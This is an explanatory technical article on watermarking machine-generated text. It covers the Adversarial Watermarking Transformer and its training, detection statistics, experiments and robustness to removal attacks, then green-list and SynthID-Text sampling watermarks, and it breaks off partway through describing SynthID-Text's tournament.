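# The Adversarial Watermarking Transformer (AWT): a learned watermark for machine-generated text

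## How AWT hides a message in a finished text

The Adversarial Watermarking Transformer (AWT) uses two neural networks to mark text. A hiding network encodes a short string of bits in a finished text by making a few small word changes. A revealing network reads the bits back from the changed text without seeing the original. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2020; published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021) presented AWT as the first system to learn such changes end to end, without hand-written rules or example pairs of marked and unmarked text.

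AWT was designed with the situation in 2020 in mind, when OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 only through a commercial interface (an API). Customers sent in text and got text back, but never had the model itself. A company in that position may find customers generating thousands of fake news articles, and may want to recognise its model's output when it appears elsewhere.

A classifier can guess whether a person or a machine wrote a text, but its accuracy depends on the model that generated the text. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al., 2019) introduced Grover, a model that writes news articles and can be retrained to detect machine-written ones. The smallest Grover detector, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), told machine articles from human ones with 90.0% accuracy when the generator was the same size. Its accuracy fell to 79.4% against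 a generator with 355 million parameters and to 71.3% against one with 1.5 billion, where guessing gives 50%. A detector with 1.5 billion parameters raised accuracy against the largest generator to 91.6%, so the detector had to grow with the generator to stay accurate.

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito and Callison-Burch (2019) found that the sampling methods best at fooling human readers leave statistical oddities that software detects easily. Abdelnabi and Fritz drew a different lesson from the same work, that a classifier trained on text from one sampling method did poorly on text from another. Their case for watermarking rested more on the expectation that detection would get harder than on evidence that it had already failed.

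A watermark is a pattern in a text that readers do not notice but a matching detector can find. Its payload is the number of message bits it carries. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) calls a watermark zero-bit if it shows only whether the pattern is present, and multi-bit if it also carries a message, such as a customer account number. AWT is multi-bit because Abdelnabi and Fritz wanted the provider to be able to trace a text to a particular party. The detector's evidence is a p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would match the watermark at least as well by chance.

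Where the pattern goes in depends on how a language model writes. The model produces one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token given those already there. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

AWT is a post-hoc watermark, meaning that it is added after the text is finished, so it works on any text, no matter which model or person wrote it. Some later watermarks instead steer the choice of each token during generation.

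In Abdelnabi and Fritz's scenario, the provider runs every output through the hiding network before the customer sees it, and news platforms use a copy of the revealing network to check incoming articles. They assume the attacker has access to neither network, which is a strong assumption once several newsrooms have a copy. The scheme also does nothing about people who run their own language model, since they skip the marking step. Abdelnabi and Fritz respond that training such a model is expensive, citing an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3.

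### Synonym tables and the traces they leave

Researchers were hiding bits in prose long before AWT. *The Hiding Virtues of Ambiguity* (Topkara, Topkara and Atallah, 2006) used WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups English words into sets of synonyms. A secret key sorts the usable words into two roughly equal halves, one standing for 1 and the other for 0. The program then replaces each usable word in the text with a synonym that carries the next bit of the message. If several synonyms carry the right bit, it picks the most ambiguous one, which makes it harder for an attacker's software to recover the original word. For example, if "affect" and "touch" could both replace the verb "impact", it picks "touch", which has fifteen senses to five for "affect". Reading the message back requires only the key and a series of dictionary lookups.

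In one colouring that Topkara and colleagues report, only about 24,000 words carried a bit, while about 172,000 carried none. According to the survey in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), edit-based systems of this kind typically hid one or two bits per sentence, and the hidden messages survived editing poorly.

Earlier methods based on synonym substitution left detectable traces. In *Attacks on Lexical Natural Language Steganography Systems*, Taskiran, Topkara and colleagues ran one such program, T-Lex, on *Pride and Prejudice*, and it changed "say nothing of the bad" to "say nada of the bad". They then trained statistical models of three-word sequences on altered and unaltered news sentences and fed the results to a classifier. It identified altered sentences with 84.9% accuracy, though many of the isolated sentences it flagged were unaltered.

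T-Lex was an easy target because it avoided ambiguous words, which pushed it towards rare ones. Topkara and colleagues sought out ambiguous words instead. But Abdelnabi and Fritz object to both systems because a fixed list of swaps shifts word counts systematically, and an attacker who notices the shift can find and remove the watermark. They wanted substitutions that depend on the sentence, so that there would be no list to discover.

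### An idea from images

AWT adapts a method for hiding messages in images. In *HiDDeN*, Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) jointly trained an encoder network to hide a bit string in an image and a decoder network to recover it, so the two learned a code that nobody had designed. A third network, the adversary, estimated whether an image held a message. Training added up three penalties: one for the difference between the original and altered images, one for errors in the recovered message, and one on the encoder when the adversary estimated correctly. Zhu and colleagues also applied distortions such as blurring and cropping between the encoder and decoder during training, so that the code would survive them. AWT keeps the three networks and three penalties but omits the distortion step.

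Hiding a message is easier in an image than in a text, because a network can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. There is nothing halfway between the words "at" and "on", and a short passage has few places where a change would go unnoticed. The lack of a halfway point is also an obstacle to training, and AWT needs a special technique to get around it.

### From input text to marked text

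AWT hides a 4-bit message, one of sixteen possible, in each segment of about 80 words. The network that hides the message is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which computes each word's representation partly from those of the surrounding words. It is structured like a translation system, except that its input and output are both English.

An encoder turns each word of the segment into a vector of 512 numbers, adds information about the word's position, and passes the result through three transformer layers. It then averages over all the words to get a single vector for the segment. A fully connected layer converts the four message bits into another vector of 512 numbers. AWT adds the two vectors, and the sum represents both the text and the message.

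A text decoder then rewrites the segment word by word. The network adds the combined vector to the decoder's input at every step, so the message can influence any word. The decoder also sees the encoder's output for the original text. In training, it receives the original words shifted by one place and must predict the next one. Because the target is the input text, Abdelnabi and Fritz needed no examples of correctly watermarked text, but training on this task alone would only teach the decoder to copy.

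At each position, the text decoder gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and AWT must then choose one. This choice would normally block training. A network learns by computing gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each parameter would change the penalty. A tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the chosen word the same, so the gradient is zero and the revealing network's errors can't be used to adjust the hiding network.

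AWT borrows its solution from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Suppose the decoder gives word $i$ the probability $\pi_i$. The method adds a random number $g_i$, drawn from what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution, to each log-probability. Picking the word with the highest total is then the same as drawing a word at random according to the probabilities. For the gradients, the method replaces that hard pick with a smooth version:

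$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

A lower temperature $\tau$ brings the smooth version closer to a hard choice but makes the gradients noisier. AWT uses 0.5. If the decoder gives "at" a probability of 0.6 and "on" 0.4, and the random numbers are equal, the formula yields about 0.69 and 0.31. AWT passes only the word "at" to the other networks, because they read real words. To compute the gradients, it uses the 0.69–0.31 mixture, which, unlike a single word, responds to small changes. Jang and colleagues call this combination the straight-through version. The gradient is approximate, but it lets all the networks train together.

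The revealing network is another transformer encoder. It takes the output segment, averages over the words, and gives the probability that each of the four bits is 1. It does not use the original text. No particular word stands for a particular bit, so the evidence for each bit may lie anywhere in the 80 words. A discriminator of similar design takes marked and unmarked segments and estimates which are marked. All the networks share one table of word vectors. The text encoder and the revealing network also share their other weights, which Abdelnabi and Fritz found made training converge faster.

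### Losses that compete

A loss is a number that training pushes down. Write $S$ for the original segment, $S'$ for the output, $b_i$ for the true message bits and $q$ for their number, here four. The reconstruction loss rewards copying:

$$L_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_D(S)\right]$$

where $p_D(S)$ is the probability that the text decoder gives to the original words. The message loss is the binary cross-entropy between the true bits and the revealing network's probabilities $p_M(b_i)$ that they are 1:

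$$L_m = -\sum_{i=1}^{q} \left[\, b_i \log p_M(b_i) + (1-b_i)\log\left(1-p_M(b_i)\right) \right]$$

If the revealing network cannot distinguish a 0 from a 1 and outputs 0.5 for every bit, the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, per bit and about 2.77 for the whole message. Confident correct outputs bring the total close to zero, and a confident wrong output adds far more loss than an output of 0.5.

For the discriminator, let $A$ be the probability it gives to a text being unmarked. Its own loss, and the adversarial loss that trains the hiding network against it, are

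$$L_{disc} = -\log A(S) - \log\left(1-A(S')\right), \qquad L_A = -\log A(S')$$

The discriminator improves by giving marked text a low $A$, and the hiding network improves by producing marked text that gets a high one. Training alternates between them. The hiding and revealing networks minimise a weighted sum:

$$L_1 = w_A L_A + w_{rec} L_{rec} + w_m L_m$$

No output can make all three loss terms as small as possible. A perfect copy of the input text keeps the reconstruction and adversarial losses low, but it is identical for all sixteen messages, so the revealing network can only guess which one was intended. Giving each message its own rare, out-of-place word would make it easiest to recover, but the discriminator would detect the word immediately. Training therefore finds a compromise that depends on how the three terms are weighted.

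Abdelnabi and Fritz had to give the message loss more weight than the other losses, because copying the text is much easier to learn than hiding a message in it. With equal weights, the model learned to copy and the message loss never came down. They suggest a message weight of about five times the others and report that the exact values mattered little. The published training commands, in S-Abdelnabi's *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer (AWT)* code repository, use weights of 5 for the message and 1.5 each for reconstruction and the adversary, a ratio of a little over three.

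The reconstruction loss has a gap in it. It depends only on the probability that the decoder gives to the original word, and takes no account of which other word gets the remainder. Replacing "at" with "on" can cost exactly as much as replacing it with "were". Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore trained the network again, starting from the result of the initial training, with two further losses:

$$L_{sem} = \lVert F(S) - F(S') \rVert, \qquad L_{LM} = -\sum_i \log p_{LM}(W'_i \mid W'_{<i})$$

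Here $F$ is a ready-made network from Facebook that turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning, so the semantic loss $L_{sem}$ grows as the output's meaning moves away from the original's. The language-model loss $L_{LM}$ penalises broken grammar by adding up how improbable each output word $W'_i$ is, given the words before it, according to a separate language model that Abdelnabi and Fritz had trained on the same corpus. Both losses are needed because a fluent sentence can state the opposite of the original, and a clumsy one can keep its meaning. $F$ and the language model stay frozen throughout. Abdelnabi and Fritz held these losses back until the fine-tuning stage mainly to save time, since there is no point in judging the style of a network's output before it can copy a sentence. In the repository's commands for this stage, the semantic and message losses each have a weight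 of 6, the reconstruction loss 2, the language-model loss 1.3 and the adversarial loss 1.

AWT is small by current standards. Its encoder and text decoder have three layers each, with a vector size of 512. Each of the two training stages ran for 200 passes over WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles with 2 million words for training and a vocabulary of just over 30,000. The articles were written by humans, although AWT is meant to mark machine output. Abdelnabi and Fritz argue that a method applied to finished text can treat the two alike, and that a standard corpus allows a fairer test.

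When AWT works well, its changes are hard to spot. It changed "a small airstrip was built at the ruins" to "a small airstrip was built on the ruins", and "the ancient city is built from limestone" to "the ancient city is built with limestone". Abdelnabi and Fritz got these results by using the random numbers in the Gumbel step to generate 20 versions of each segment, then keeping the one with the highest probability under the language model. No dictionary lists "from" and "with" as synonyms, and they are interchangeable in that sentence but not in many others, so a fixed table of synonyms cannot make this substitution. AWT also makes many worse substitutions, as Abdelnabi and Fritz's own tests show.

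### Deciding whether a text carries the watermark

Four decoded bits are not enough to show that a text is watermarked, because the revealing network outputs four bits for any text, marked or not. The provider therefore splits a long text into segments and embeds part of a longer watermark in each, repeating the watermark if the text is long enough. To check a suspect article, the detector decodes every segment, joins the bits and counts how many match the expected sequence.

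The count feeds a standard statistical test, which Abdelnabi and Fritz took from Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*. That team, mostly at Google, wanted to keep the company's own machine translations out of the web data on which it trained new translation systems. The null hypothesis is that the text is unmarked and each bit agrees with probability 0.5, like a coin toss. The chance of $k$ or more agreements among $n$ bits is then

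$$\Pr(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.5^{\,n}$$

The detector declares the text marked if this p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance. The threshold is also the maximum rate of false positives, so at 0.05 the detector wrongly flags up to one in twenty unmarked texts. Abdelnabi and Fritz tried thresholds of 0.05 and 0.01.

A single segment can never pass, because all four bits agree by chance 1 time in 16 (0.0625), which is above 0.05. Two segments can pass if seven of their eight bits agree (0.035), but at the stricter threshold all eight must agree. Abdelnabi and Fritz accept that this rules out very short texts such as tweets, and they aim at news articles.

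An 800-word article gives ten segments and 40 bits. An unmarked article should match about 20 of those bits, and the table shows how quickly the odds of matching more shrink. The last column applies to a provider that has issued 1,000 different watermarks and compares the article with each one.

| Matching bits out of 40 | Chance of at least this many, one watermark | Upper limit on the chance of any false match, 1,000 watermarks |
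|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.040 | no useful limit |
| 28 | 0.0083 | no useful limit |
| 32 | 0.000091 | 0.091 |
| 34 | 0.0000042 | 0.0042 |

At least 34 of the 40 bits, or 85%, would match by chance only about 4 times in a million. AWT can therefore tolerate some decoding errors on a long text, since the evidence is still very strong when the revealing network gets six bits wrong.

The calculation depends on the coin-toss assumption. Abdelnabi and Fritz found that on unmarked text the decoded bits matched the watermark 49.9% of the time, which establishes the average match rate but not how much it varies between texts. If the provider draws its watermark at random, the formula is exact when averaged over all the watermarks it might have drawn. For one fixed watermark tested on many articles, the formula holds only if the decoded bits also behave like independent tosses, and a network that tends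 to return the same four bits for similar prose would break that condition. Venugopal and colleagues had a related problem when they derived bits from single words, because common words appeared so often that false positives rose far above the nominal rate.

Tracing a text to a particular customer requires a stricter test, because each extra watermark checked is another chance for a coincidental match. Checking an article against 1,000 watermarks multiplies the chance of a false match by up to 1,000. At a threshold of 0.01 per watermark, an article containing none of them would still match about ten customers on average. To keep the overall risk below 1 in 100, the provider has to require 34 matching bits, compared with 28 for a single watermark. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) derives the same pattern for watermarks that give each user a separate key.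 Its bound on false positives rises with the number of keys and falls with the length of the text. It proposes reserving part of the text for a mark that all users share and checking the individual keys only if that mark is present. A provider could do the same with AWT by starting every customer's watermark with the same few segments, but this would leave fewer bits to tell the customers apart.

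## What AWT's authors measured

Abdelnabi and Fritz tested AWT on WikiText-2 articles that the networks had not seen in training. They cut the articles into 80-word segments, hid a random 4-bit message in each, and measured bit accuracy, the share of bits that the revealing network recovered correctly. Guessing gives 50%. Because people wrote the articles, these 2021 results don't directly measure how well AWT works on a language model's output.

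Abdelnabi and Fritz also measured how much the hidden message damaged the text, using two scores. Meteor, which comes from machine-translation research, matches the words of the output to those of the original, allows for synonyms, and gives identical texts a score of 1. But two outputs with the same number of changed words can get similar Meteor scores even if only one still makes sense. They therefore added the SBERT distance, which is lower when the output and the original are closer in meaning. Like the semantic loss in training, it compares vectors that represent the meanings of the two texts, but a different network computes the vectors.

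### What each stage of training adds

To find out what each part of the training contributes, Abdelnabi and Fritz compared full AWT with two reduced versions. One skipped the fine-tuning stage, which adds losses for meaning and grammar. The other skipped that stage and also lacked the discriminator, the network trained to detect marked text. They averaged the results over ten runs with different random messages.

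| Version | Bit accuracy | Meteor | SBERT distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AWT | 97.04% | 0.962 | 1.26 |
| Without fine-tuning | 95.13% | 0.943 | 1.73 |
| Without fine-tuning or discriminator | 96.15% | 0.938 | 2.29 |

All three versions recover the message well, but they differ in how they change the text. Without a discriminator, the hiding network learned an easy code in which it replaced common words with rare names. "He was appointed the commanding officer" became "He was appointed Bunbury commanding officer", and in another sentence "Milton" replaced "the" twice. Names such as Bunbury, Lucas and Ashurbanipal became some of the most frequent words in the output, while "the" became less common, so a simple word count would reveal the change. The problem barely affects the Meteor score (0.938 against 0.943), but it does show up in the SBERT distance.

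Adding the discriminator pushed the network towards ordinary words, though the resulting sentences didn't always read naturally. Before fine-tuning, AWT sometimes put an end-of-sentence marker in the middle of a sentence. For example, it replaced "which" with one in "the Business Corporation, which was formed by a group of leaders from the area". After fine-tuning, it kept "which" and changed "from the area" to "at the area", which is still slightly wrong but much less noticeable.

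Full AWT also makes grammatical errors. It turned "government officials had been suspected" into "government officials at been suspected" and "He is also present" into "He is could present". Abdelnabi and Fritz found that such errors often occur when the replacement is a different part of speech from the original word.

They argue that AWT leaves no obvious statistical trace, because it usually keeps even the words it changes most often and has no fixed replacement for any of them. The counts of word changes in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Machine Learning* (Abdelnabi, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that includes the AWT experiments, mostly support this. AWT kept "at" 1,101 times and replaced it with another tracked word 905 times, most often "of", "on" or "from". "Also" is an exception. AWT kept it 202 times and replaced it with another tracked word 617 times, but replaced other tracked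 words with "also" only 349 times. "Also" therefore became about a third rarer among the tracked words, a shift like the loss of "the" in the version without a discriminator.

### Paying for better text with accuracy

Abdelnabi and Fritz got the 97% figure from what they call one-sample output, running the hiding network once per segment and keeping the result. They then tried two ways of improving the text, both of which lowered the accuracy.

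Best-of-many sampling generates several marked versions of a text, discards any that match the original, and keeps the one a separate language model scores as most natural. This method produced the airstrip and limestone examples. As the number of versions grows, the selected one tends to be closer to the input text and carries a weaker signal. Accuracy fell from 97% with one sample to about 86% with the best of 20 and about 85% with the best of 30. The SBERT distance fell from 1.26 to 0.94 with the best of 20.

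The selection step uses only text quality to choose among candidates. It does not check whether the revealing network can still decode the message, although a provider owns that network and could run it on every candidate. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be avoidable, but Abdelnabi and Fritz did not report testing this.

To check whether the language model was a good measure of quality, they picked the best of ten versions by eye for each of 100 input sentences. In 92 cases, the language model, the SBERT distance or both selected the same version. When they compared the two automatic metrics on 200 sentences, the language model selected the better version in 22% of cases and SBERT in 9%. In the rest, the two selected the same version or equally good ones.

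Selective encoding instead leaves some segments unmarked. The provider marks each segment once, measures how much less natural it has become, and restores the original if the damage exceeds a threshold. The thresholds in S-Abdelnabi's code repository keep the mark in 75% to 95% of segments. Detection works without a record of which segments are marked, because the unmarked ones match at about the rate of chance. If three quarters of the segments match at 97% and the rest at 50%, the overall accuracy is about 85%, close to that of best-of-many sampling. Leaving some text unmarked also makes the watermark harder for an attacker to find.

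The lower accuracy that comes with best-of-many sampling matters little if the provider only wants to recognise its own output, but it matters much more if the provider wants to identify the customer. Take an 800-word article with 40 hidden bits, and suppose that errors occur independently in each bit. At 86% accuracy, the detector would find at least 28 matching bits, enough for the 0.01 threshold, in more than 99% of marked articles. Tracing the article to one of 1,000 customers takes at least 34 matching bits, which only about 68% of marked articles would have. At 97% accuracy, nearly all of them would.

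A provider can recover some accuracy by hiding the same four bits in several segments and averaging the revealing network's probabilities. Using two segments instead of one improved accuracy at every setting that Abdelnabi and Fritz tried, and using up to four improved it further. But each repetition takes up space that could have carried other bits, so repetition helps most when the message is short and the text is long. They offer no remedy for short texts, because fitting a longer watermark into a few sentences would severely damage the text.

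### Can a classifier or a reader tell?

A watermark has secrecy if someone without the detector can't distinguish marked text from unmarked text. Secrecy matters because an attacker who can recognise marked text can keep editing it until it no longer looks marked. To measure secrecy, Abdelnabi and Fritz marked half of the training text with random messages, left the other half unmarked, and trained classifiers to tell the halves apart. No passage appeared in both forms, since a real attacker would not have the originals.

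They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are really marked with the share of marked texts that the classifier flags. Random guessing would score 0.5. Against one-sample output from the version without a discriminator, a transformer scored 0.89, an LSTM (an older type of neural network) 0.80, and a simple classifier that only counts words 0.98. Adding the discriminator, even without fine-tuning, lowered the three scores to 0.65, 0.56 and 0.63. Taking the best of 20 samples from that version lowered the transformer's score further, to 0.59. The transformer scored 0.53 against full AWT with the best of 20 samples.

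That last score, 0.53, is close to guessing, but it comes from one type of classifier looking at one short segment at a time. The word counter had worked on passages of up to 800 words, and it did best against the version without a discriminator. The score does not rule out that an attacker with a whole article, or a hundred articles from the same provider, could combine hints that are too weak to use in a single segment.

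Six human judges also rated sentences from 0 to 5 for how natural, grammatical and understandable they were. They saw AWT's best-of-20 output, untouched sentences, and sentences watermarked by synonym substitution, in random order. Untouched text averaged 4.65, AWT 4.5 and synonym substitution 3.42. The untouched text fell short of 5, probably because WikiText-2 contains processing symbols that make some sentences hard to read.

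Only six judges took part, and they rated each sentence on its own, so a fluent sentence that had lost its original meaning could still get a 5. *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models* (2023) later tested AWT and found that it disrupted the meaning of sentences.

The synonym method in these tests was Abdelnabi and Fritz's own implementation of the approach of Topkara and colleagues, with the same four bits per segment. It recovered 83.28% of bits, against 86.3% for best-of-20 AWT. Its SBERT distance was 3.62, nearly four times AWT's 0.94, and a transformer detected its output with an F1 of 0.98. The method has two problems that AWT avoids. Some segments contain too few words from its fixed list to hold the whole message. The program also has to replace words in the original text that already stand for a bit, so that the detector does not misread them, and this adds more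 changes. AWT did better on every measure, but the synonym approach was already fifteen years old.

### What survives an attack

Robustness is how much of the watermark remains after someone edits the text. An attacker wants to destroy the message while keeping the text usable, so Abdelnabi and Fritz reported the relative changes in both accuracy and SBERT distance. For example, a 12.6% drop from 97.04% leaves an accuracy of about 85%, and a 66% rise in SBERT distance means the distance is 66% greater than the watermark alone caused.

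Random edits did little harm to the message. Deleting 5% to 20% of the words, or replacing that share with synonyms, cut accuracy by at most 6.5% and raised the SBERT distance by 86% to 577%. The evidence for each bit can be spread across a segment, so losing a few words at random seldom erases it.

A denoiser is a network that learns to repair damaged text. Abdelnabi and Fritz trained one on ordinary text with random errors, then ran it on marked text to test whether it would repair the watermark as if it were damage. It cut full AWT's accuracy by only 1.93%, to about 95%. It cut the accuracy of the version without a discriminator by 47.92%, to the level of chance, and also brought the text closer to the original. That version makes substitutions like "Bunbury" for "the", which are easy to repair, while full AWT makes ones like "on" for "at", which may not look like errors. The discriminator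 thus made the watermark harder to remove as well as harder to notice. Adding random word changes before denoising worked better for the attacker, but a 10% loss of accuracy came with a 319% rise in SBERT distance.

The most serious attacks came from someone who knows AWT's design and training data but has no access to the provider's networks. This attacker trains a second AWT and can use it in two ways. Writing a new watermark over the old one reduced the original's accuracy to about 85% and raised the SBERT distance by 66%. The attacker can also collect pairs of texts from before and after the second model marked them, and train a network to undo the marking. This reduced accuracy to about 86% and raised the SBERT distance by only 11%, the best trade-off for the attacker among all the methods tested.

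Neither attack removed the watermark, because two AWT models trained from different random starting points learn different codes. When Abdelnabi and Fritz had each model decode the other's messages, the models got 51.8% and 53.2% of the bits right. Knowing how AWT works therefore helps an attacker much less than having the trained networks.

An attacker with access to the original model can defeat the watermark. Writing a new message over the old one with the same hiding network cut accuracy by 46.8%, to just above chance, mostly because the network reversed its own earlier changes. A network trained to undo that specific model's marks lowered accuracy to about 55% and more than halved the SBERT distance, leaving the attacker with better text and almost no watermark. Abdelnabi and Fritz consider access to the original model less realistic. They did not test the intermediate case, in which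 an attacker obtains a newsroom's copy of the revealing network and can check each edit against it.

All these attacks are automatic, and none of them paraphrases a text by restructuring its sentences. Abdelnabi and Fritz also exclude people who revise machine-written articles by hand. They argue that manual editing removes the main attraction of machine-written fake news, that one person can produce it in bulk. This argument is reasonable for a site with thousands of fake articles, but much less so for someone who needs a single convincing one.

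### Two settings behind one set of headlines

AWT's best results come from different kinds of output. The 97% accuracy and most of the robustness figures come from one-sample output. The 0.53 secrecy score and the human rating of 4.5 come from best-of-20 output, where accuracy is about 86%.

| Measurement on full AWT | One sample | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bit accuracy | 97.0% | 86.3% |
| SBERT distance | 1.26 | 0.94 |
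| Transformer classifier's F1 | not reported | 0.53 |
| Human rating, 0 to 5 | not reported | 4.5 |
| Accuracy after denoising | about 95% | not reported |
| Accuracy after a second AWT overwrites the mark | about 85% | not reported |
| Accuracy after a trained network undoes the mark | about 86% | not reported |

Abdelnabi and Fritz say which setting they used for each test, and they ran the random edits on both settings. But they did not show that any single setting is at once accurate, hard to detect, pleasant to read and resistant to the stronger attacks. If overwriting reduced accuracy by the same 12.6% on best-of-20 output, accuracy would fall from 86% to about 75%, or 30 matching bits out of 40 on average. That would usually still be enough to recognise the provider's text, but it would rarely identify one customer among 1,000. *Robust Multi-bit Natural Language Watermarking through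 Invariant Features* (2023) later found AWT's error rate too high for a reliable watermark even before any attack.

### Hiding the message while the model writes

Abdelnabi and Fritz also tried embedding the message during generation. They added the message to an LSTM language model's input at every word and trained the model together with a second network that recovered the message from the generated words. The language model had to predict the next word well while letting the message influence its predictions.

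They judged the quality of the writing by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 60 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. Making the message highly readable raised perplexity by around 12 points. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017), which introduced this type of model, had reported 65.8 on WikiText-2, so 12 points is an increase of nearly a fifth. Giving the message less weight in training made the increase smaller but the message harder to read.

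The bigger problem was that accuracy dropped when the model had to continue from its own words, as it does in actual use. In the first measurement, it had predicted each word of a real article from the real words before it. The drop occurred even though the model took its most probable word at each step. Averaging over two sentences recovered some of the loss. Abdelnabi and Fritz expected accuracy to be even harder to maintain with the random sampling that providers normally use for open-ended writing, because it makes the output more varied.

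This was their main reason for rewriting finished text, where it doesn't matter how the language model chose its words. The hiding network can also process the whole segment before changing anything, whereas a model that is still writing has only the preceding text. But their experiment covered one small model that had to learn its code through training, so it provides little evidence about methods that leave the language model unchanged and adjust only how each token is chosen. Abdelnabi later acknowledged that such methods have the advantage of needing no additional network to embed the watermark.

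## Watermarks made during generation: the green list and SynthID-Text

Unlike AWT, which alters finished text, a sampling-time watermark is added while the language model generates text, and it needs no training. The model computes its probabilities as usual, and the watermark changes only how the software picks the next token. Two examples are the green list, which researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, and SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind built for its Gemini chatbot. In their basic forms both are zero-bit, so neither can identify a customer.

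### Colouring the vocabulary

A language model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits $l$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_i e^{l_i}}$$

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, change the logits just before this conversion. For each new token, their software takes four steps:

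1. It feeds the previous token and a secret key into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random, colouring a share $\gamma$ of the tokens green and the rest red.
3. It adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token.
4. It converts the logits to probabilities and draws the next token.

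Adding $\delta$ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by $e^\delta$, which is about 7.4 when $\delta$ is 2. If $P_{green}$ and $P_{red}$ are the total probabilities of the two colours before the change, a green token's new probability is

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{e^{\delta}\, p_k}{P_{red} + e^{\delta} P_{green}}$$

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example sentence "The weather today was cold and…", which could end in "grey" or "overcast". Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4. If only "overcast" is green and $\delta$ is 2, its probability rises to 0.83. After a different word, the colours would change, and "grey" might get the advantage.

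The detector needs the key but not the language model. It works out the colours again from the text, counts the green tokens $G$ among all $T$ tokens, and compares the count with the $\gamma T$ that chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The result, $z$, is how many standard deviations the count is above the number expected by chance. AWT's detector also counts matches, but it needs a neural network to find them.

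Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme by having OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue news articles. With half the vocabulary green, $\delta$ set to 2 and passages of 200 tokens, a passage needs at least 129 green tokens to exceed a $z$ of 4. Watermarked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Lowering $\delta$ to 1 reduced detection to 76.7%, while raising it to 5 increased detection to 99.6% but distorted the writing more.

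The nominal false-positive rate at that threshold is 3 in 100,000. The detector flagged none of the roughly 500 human-written passages in this test, but that sample is too small to confirm such a low rate. The calculation also assumes that whether one token is green is independent of the others. Repeated phrases break this assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes the name twenty times adds twenty green tokens to the count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

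Hashing only one previous token also makes the colours easier to discover. An attacker with enough marked text can count which words follow a given token unusually often. Hashing several previous tokens creates far too many combinations for an attacker to count this way, but it makes the watermark more fragile, because changing one word reshuffles the colours for several tokens after it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend hashing two or three tokens in the simple version of the scheme.

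### Text with no room for a watermark

The 1.6% of marked passages that escaped were mostly low in entropy, meaning the model had few likely options for what to write next. After "Barack", a model may give "Obama" a probability of 0.999. Even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green, a $\delta$ of 2 lowers that only to about 0.993. The model writes "Obama" regardless of its colour, so the token is no more likely to be green than in human text.

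The passages that the detector missed included an ice hockey report full of scores and times ($z$ = 2.4) and a news article that the model had reproduced almost word for word ($z$ = −1.1). When Kirchenbauer and colleagues set aside the quarter of passages with the lowest entropy, the detector caught all the rest. A larger $\delta$ could mark predictable text, but only by making the model write the wrong word.

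OPT-1.3B was a favourable model to test in this respect. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that larger models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further. The same green-list settings may therefore produce a weaker watermark in a modern chatbot's output.

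### How many words an attacker must change

To estimate how much editing the mark can withstand, Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a stricter version of the scheme, the hard rule, which bans red tokens altogether. A marked text of 1,000 tokens is then entirely green. Suppose an attacker who knows all the colours replaces 200 tokens. Each replacement can be red itself and can also turn the next token red, since the next token's colour depends on it. At worst, 400 tokens are red and 600 green, which gives

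$$z = \frac{600 - 500}{\sqrt{1000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 6.3$$

This is still far above the threshold of 4. The attacker would have to replace about 219 tokens to get below it.

The hard rule is impractical because it would often forbid "Obama" after "Barack". With the milder rule, about 80% of the tokens in the OPT test were green, so a 1,000-token text would start with about 800. The same attacker, who knows the colours, could remove 400 of those with 200 replacements, leaving fewer than chance would produce. An attacker who doesn't know the colours and swaps 200 tokens blindly would leave about 680 green, for a $z$ of about 11. The watermark's resistance to editing therefore depends heavily on keeping the key secret.

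### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text also derives its randomness from a key and the preceding text. In Dathathri and colleagues' experiments, it hashes the last four tokens. But it leaves the logits unchanged. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own distribution and selects one through a knockout tournament.

In a three-layer tournament, the software draws eight candidate tokens, which can include repeats. For each layer, the hash gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. The software compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher first-layer score from each pair, breaking ties at random. It then compares the four winners using the second layer's scores, and the last two using the third layer's. The final winner becomes the next token.

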